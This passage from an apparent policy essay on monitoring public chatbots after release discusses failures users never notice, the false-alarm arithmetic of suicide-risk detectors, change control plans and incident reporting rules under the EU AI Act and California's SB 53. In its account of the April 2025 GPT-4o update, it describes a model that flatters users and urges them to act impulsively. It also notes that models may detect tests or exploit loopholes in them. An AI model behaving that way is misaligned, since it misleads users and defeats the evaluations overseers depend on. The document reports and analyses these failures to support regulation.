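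The doctors' work is affordable. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 conversations, the grading takes about 670 hours, or roughly a month for four doctors. Writing new cases would take longer, but several providers could split the cost if the regulator tested all their products with the same secret set.

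## Monitoring, incident reports and updates after release

A chatbot could pass every test in this model duty and still fail in ways that the 2,000 written cases did not cover. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Others appear because people start using the product differently. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reported that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A test built from the previous year's conversations would have contained few such requests.

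In post-market monitoring, a provider continually collects and reviews evidence of how its product behaves in use. For mammogram software, this mostly confirms the test results, because clinics use the software much as the testers did. Monitoring is often the only way to discover a particular use or failure of a public chatbot. Tests also reveal less when models detect that they are being tested or, as Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026, exploit loopholes in the tests.

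A single check of the provider's forecasts soon after release is not enough, because a rate of misbehaviour measured in the first week may be wrong by the tenth. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one ChatGPT model was in use than when a new model replaced it. Changes to the model's standing instructions during its time in use may explain part of this variation.

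### How medical device makers learn of faults

Suppose a nurse notices that a syringe pump is delivering a drug too fast. She stops it, sets it aside and reports it with its serial number. Under US rules, the manufacturer must add her complaint to a file, decide whether to investigate, and record its reasons if it does not. If the pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or would be likely to if the fault happened again, the manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The hospital must separately report deaths and serious injuries.

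The manufacturer then looks for the cause. If it finds a sticking valve, it can search the complaint file for other pumps from the same batch, repair or recall them, and check that the repair works. It must also tell the FDA about a recall or repair intended to reduce a risk to health.

Most of this depends on the nurse. She knows the rate she set and how the patient should respond, so she can tell a faulty pump from a worsening illness. She also knows where to report the fault, and she keeps the pump so an engineer can examine it. The man with the tight chest can do almost none of this. If he comes to harm, he may never connect it with the chatbot's answer, and his doctors will probably not ask what he typed into his phone.

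Unlike the pump's manufacturer, which never sees its pumps at work, the chatbot's provider can keep a complete record of every conversation. It could therefore look for failures without waiting for anyone to report them.

### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how many failures a provider would miss if it relied on its users' reactions. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT chats, and marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

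In the most common pattern, the user simply left. In another, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and neither mentioned the mismatch. In a third, which Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had little chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. That figure is probably a better estimate of how often people who keep talking fail to object, but it excludes everyone who left after the first answer.

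The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but both could be wrong where they agreed. Most of the failures were not dangerous, and a story in the wrong style counted as much as bad medical advice, so the 79% is not an estimate for health answers.

To see whether newer models fail less often, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer the messages from 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about visibility is weaker than it looks, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them.

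Even if the true share is nearer 50% than 79%, complaints are a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails. They are also biased, because users can only complain about failures they notice. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. A programmer can run faulty code and see it break. Suppose coding and health answers each fail 1,000 times, and users complain about 400 of the coding failures but only 50 of the health failures. A provider that ranked problems by complaints would consider coding eight times as urgent.

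Complaints can fall while a product gets worse. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, and users notice 12% of them and report each one they notice, which produces 120 complaints. An update then increases the wrong answers to 1,500 a day but also makes them more persuasive, so users notice only 6%. Complaints fall by a quarter, to 90 a day, although wrong answers have risen by half.

Providers need to examine a random sample of conversations, including those that seem to have gone well. An AI grader can read most of the sample, but Potts and Sudhof point out that their graders were far more capable than the models being graded. A provider monitoring its newest model may not have a much more capable model to use as a grader.

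### A detector that is right one time in eight

Random samples show how often something goes wrong, but to help a particular person in danger, a provider needs a detector that checks every conversation. Suppose a detector for suicidal planning has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of users who are planning suicide, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of other users unflagged. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users are planning suicide in a given week. At that rate, the results for a million users would be as follows.

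| | Suicidal planning | No suicidal planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| **Not flagged** | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flag in eight is correct. The general formula, for a state with prevalence p, is

share of flags that are correct = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people who are not suicidal, but that 1% greatly outnumbers the people who are. Better sensitivity would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. For half of them to be correct, the specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%.

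Among 900 million weekly users, the detector would raise about 10.3 million flags a week. If a person spent five minutes on each, the provider would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. If false alarms were spread randomly across users each week, 41% of people who were never suicidal would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, false alarms would probably affect fewer people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and psychiatric nurses.

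### What a provider may do with a flag

There are about seven false alarms for each true case, so an action is worthwhile only if it helps a person in danger more than seven times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Asking "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" easily passes this test. The question takes a novelist a few seconds to answer, and it may be the first time anyone has asked the person in danger. Sending the police to all eight homes would be much harder to justify, since an unexpected visit can frighten or even endanger people.

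The user's reply to the question also gives the provider new evidence. Suppose the provider runs a second check on that reply, and this check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Both checks would flag about 1,354 people who are in danger and 100 who are not, so 93% of the people flagged twice would be in danger. The provider could then reasonably offer to connect them to a counsellor or to contact someone they have named. But 146 of the 1,500 people in danger would be missed by at least one check. In practice, the checks' mistakes would also overlap, because someone who hides her intentions from the first check may well hide them from the second.

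Flags can also help a provider track how common a problem is, without any action towards individual users. The provider subtracts the expected false alarms:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the share flagged is 1.141%, so the estimate is (1.141 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 0.15%. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the true prevalence would be about 0.04%. A provider that publishes such an estimate should also publish how it measured the false-alarm rate.

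A provider can count failures without knowing who wrote each message, but to help an individual, for example by calling their sister, it has to know exactly who is writing. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details from the conversations they studied, and published only overall rates. This protects people's privacy imperfectly, since a woman who mentions her town, her job and her son's rare illness may be recognisable without her name.

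The law should treat automated counts separately from flags that identify a person. A reasonable rule would let a provider run these counts on all conversations if it stored only the totals and let staff read only a small sample with the identifying details removed. Leaving out everyone who opts out would hide failures on the subjects people find most embarrassing, though some users would still object to a machine reading their private messages. The provider should use flags that identify a person only to help that person, and should delete them soon afterwards. People in the most danger may stop writing if they believe that what they confess could reach an employer or an insurer.

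### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how a provider can monitor its users' reactions and still be misled. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and it reached all users by the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

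The problem came partly from training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with a set of "reward signals" and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

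OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release. The results on its standard test questions generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the test and trial results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

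The user trial could not have settled the question because it measured whether people liked the answers, and users who enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant give that answer a thumbs-up. The new reward signal had also trained the model to produce answers people liked.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI was able to respond quickly partly because flattery is easy to notice when it affects millions of conversations at once. If the update had made ChatGPT slightly less likely to ask about jaw pain, a weekend of feedback would probably not have revealed the problem.

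Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates, as it had failed to do with this one. These changes were sensible but did not catch every problem. August's version of GPT-5 performed poorly in difficult conversations about mental health.

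### Change control plans

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Makers of medical devices have generally had to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. For software that learns from new data, this could mean a new application every few months.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make significant changes to an AI-enabled device without a new FDA application each time, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application.

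The maker of the mammogram software might plan to retrain it for a fifth make of X-ray machine. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of cancers in 1,000 new images from that machine, and to do no worse on the other four. If the new version passes, the maker can release it. Extending the software later to look for heart disease as well would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

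Such a plan would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and would be unlikely to have put one in a plan. But a plan would have helped by setting the decision rule before anyone saw the results. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against good ratings when it already had both and a release was waiting. A plan could have required a delay whenever testers had unexplained doubts, whatever the ratings. It could also have required tests of the combined update, since the changes caused trouble mainly in combination.

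A public chatbot has no single intended purpose, but its provider could still use a version of this plan. The provider would list behaviours that no update may make worse by more than a stated margin, and would add a test whenever monitoring found a new failure. Long lists produce false alarms. If the list has 200 tests and each has a 1% chance of failing a harmless update, such an update has an 87% chance of failing at least one. The provider should therefore repeat a failed test on fresh conversations before blocking the update.

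Updates also fix faults, so delaying every update for weeks could do more harm than it prevented. An exception for urgent corrections would avoid this, as long as the provider tested them fully afterwards. The provider should also have to keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI was able to undo its mistake in about a day because it still had the old model.

### Three duties to report incidents

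The law may require a provider that finds a serious failure to report it. The European Union has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | High-risk systems (AI Act, Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | Frontier models (California, SB 53) |
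|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Mainly catastrophic harm, loss of control or theft of a model that injures someone, and some deception of the developer by its model |
| **Deadline** | 2 days for infrastructure and widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
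| **Recipient** | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. For AI in medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights must be reported under this article, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

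Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. Under the Omnibus, most incident reports also go to the AI Office when the same company develops both the model and the system, as OpenAI and Google do. The law firm Cooley notes that this also applies to companies in the same corporate group.

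It is unclear when the duties for high-risk systems begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has no such system to report on until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 should have applied from August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the final version was still unpublished after the Omnibus became law.

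The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies. Article 55 only requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines in the table come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which discusses the Commission's template for these reports. A provider also sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Serious harm to health includes mental harm, which matters a great deal for chatbots.

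### A harm spread thinly over many users

Suppose an update makes a chatbot leave out advice to get urgent care in 2% of emergencies, up from 1%. If 100,000 people ask it about an emergency each week, 1,000 more of them won't be told to get urgent care. If one in 50 of those people dies because they get care too late, the update causes 20 more deaths a week.

Nobody outside the company would probably notice. The deaths happen in different towns, and each family and doctor sees only one. Many people with heart attacks wait too long to get care even when no chatbot is involved, so no single death looks unusual.

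Article 73 of the EU AI Act would probably not require a report of deaths caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice, because few public chatbots are high-risk systems. California's SB 53 wouldn't either. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Twenty deaths a week in separate conversations would not count as one incident, however long they continued. Bad medical advice is also not among the kinds of conduct the definition lists.

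Article 55 comes closest. It covers the models behind the largest chatbots, and its definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes events that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. But the provider can report a death only if it learns of it and suspects that its chatbot contributed. It might hear of a few cases from lawyers or journalists, most likely those in which the chatbot wrote something shocking, while an ordinary reply that left out one sentence would rarely reach the news.

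The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning of "potentially harmful patterns" as one aim of incident reports. Reports can reveal a pattern only if someone recognises the individual incidents, which fails to happen here. For breaches of fundamental rights, the draft uses scale to exclude cases. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a provider has to report such a breach only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, a limit meant to prevent a flood of reports.

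The provider, however, could easily find the pattern in its own records. If it checked 5,000 emergency conversations a week, it would count about 50 failures before the update and 100 after it. European medical device law already has a duty suited to this kind of evidence. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks, even if nobody has proved that the device caused a particular injury.

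### A workable trigger

A similar duty for public chatbots would need to specify an event, a unit, a rate, a deadline and a recipient. If any is missing, a provider can comply while reporting little. The numbers below are examples.

| Part | Example for health answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | The conversation ends without advice to get urgent care that the patient needed | The provider decides afterwards what counts as a failure |
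| **Unit** | Conversations in which someone describes an emergency | Millions of harmless conversations dilute the rate |
| **Rate** | 75 or more failures in a weekly random sample of 5,000 | The provider reports either every failure or none |
| **Deadline** | First report within 5 days of the count, full report within 30 | The provider waits until it has established the cause |
| **Recipient** | One regulator that can order changes and compare providers | Several authorities each see a few cases |

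The failure rate that triggers a report has to be high enough that chance alone rarely produces it. If the chatbot normally fails in 1% of emergencies, the weekly sample will contain about 50 failures, and the count would reach 75 by chance only about once in 30 years. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, there would be a more than 99% chance of the count reaching 75 in the first week. A sample of 500 conversations a week would be cheaper, but the provider would expect only five failures a week before the update and ten after it, and would need several weeks to tell the difference.

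Finding the emergencies is the hardest part of this example. A detector can select likely ones for doctors or an AI grader to confirm, but it will miss people like the man who blames his lunch, and the chatbot may fail most often with them. The provider should therefore also have doctors check a random sample of ordinary conversations about minor complaints for emergencies the detector missed. Even then, the transcript may lack the decisive fact: if the man never mentions his jaw, a doctor reading it can see only that the chatbot failed to ask.

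The reporting deadline should run from the date of the count, and the law should require the provider to do the count. If the duty to report began only when a company "becomes aware" of harm, the company could most easily avoid it by not looking for harm. Legislators would still need a separate requirement to report any single grave event, such as a death after a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged suicide, even if the overall rate has not changed.

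The provider should usually correct the fault without waiting for the regulator to finish reviewing the report, because each week of delay could lead to deaths. It should keep a working copy of the faulty version, including its instructions and filters, so that investigators can still test it. The regulator should send a description of the fault to other providers within days, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.
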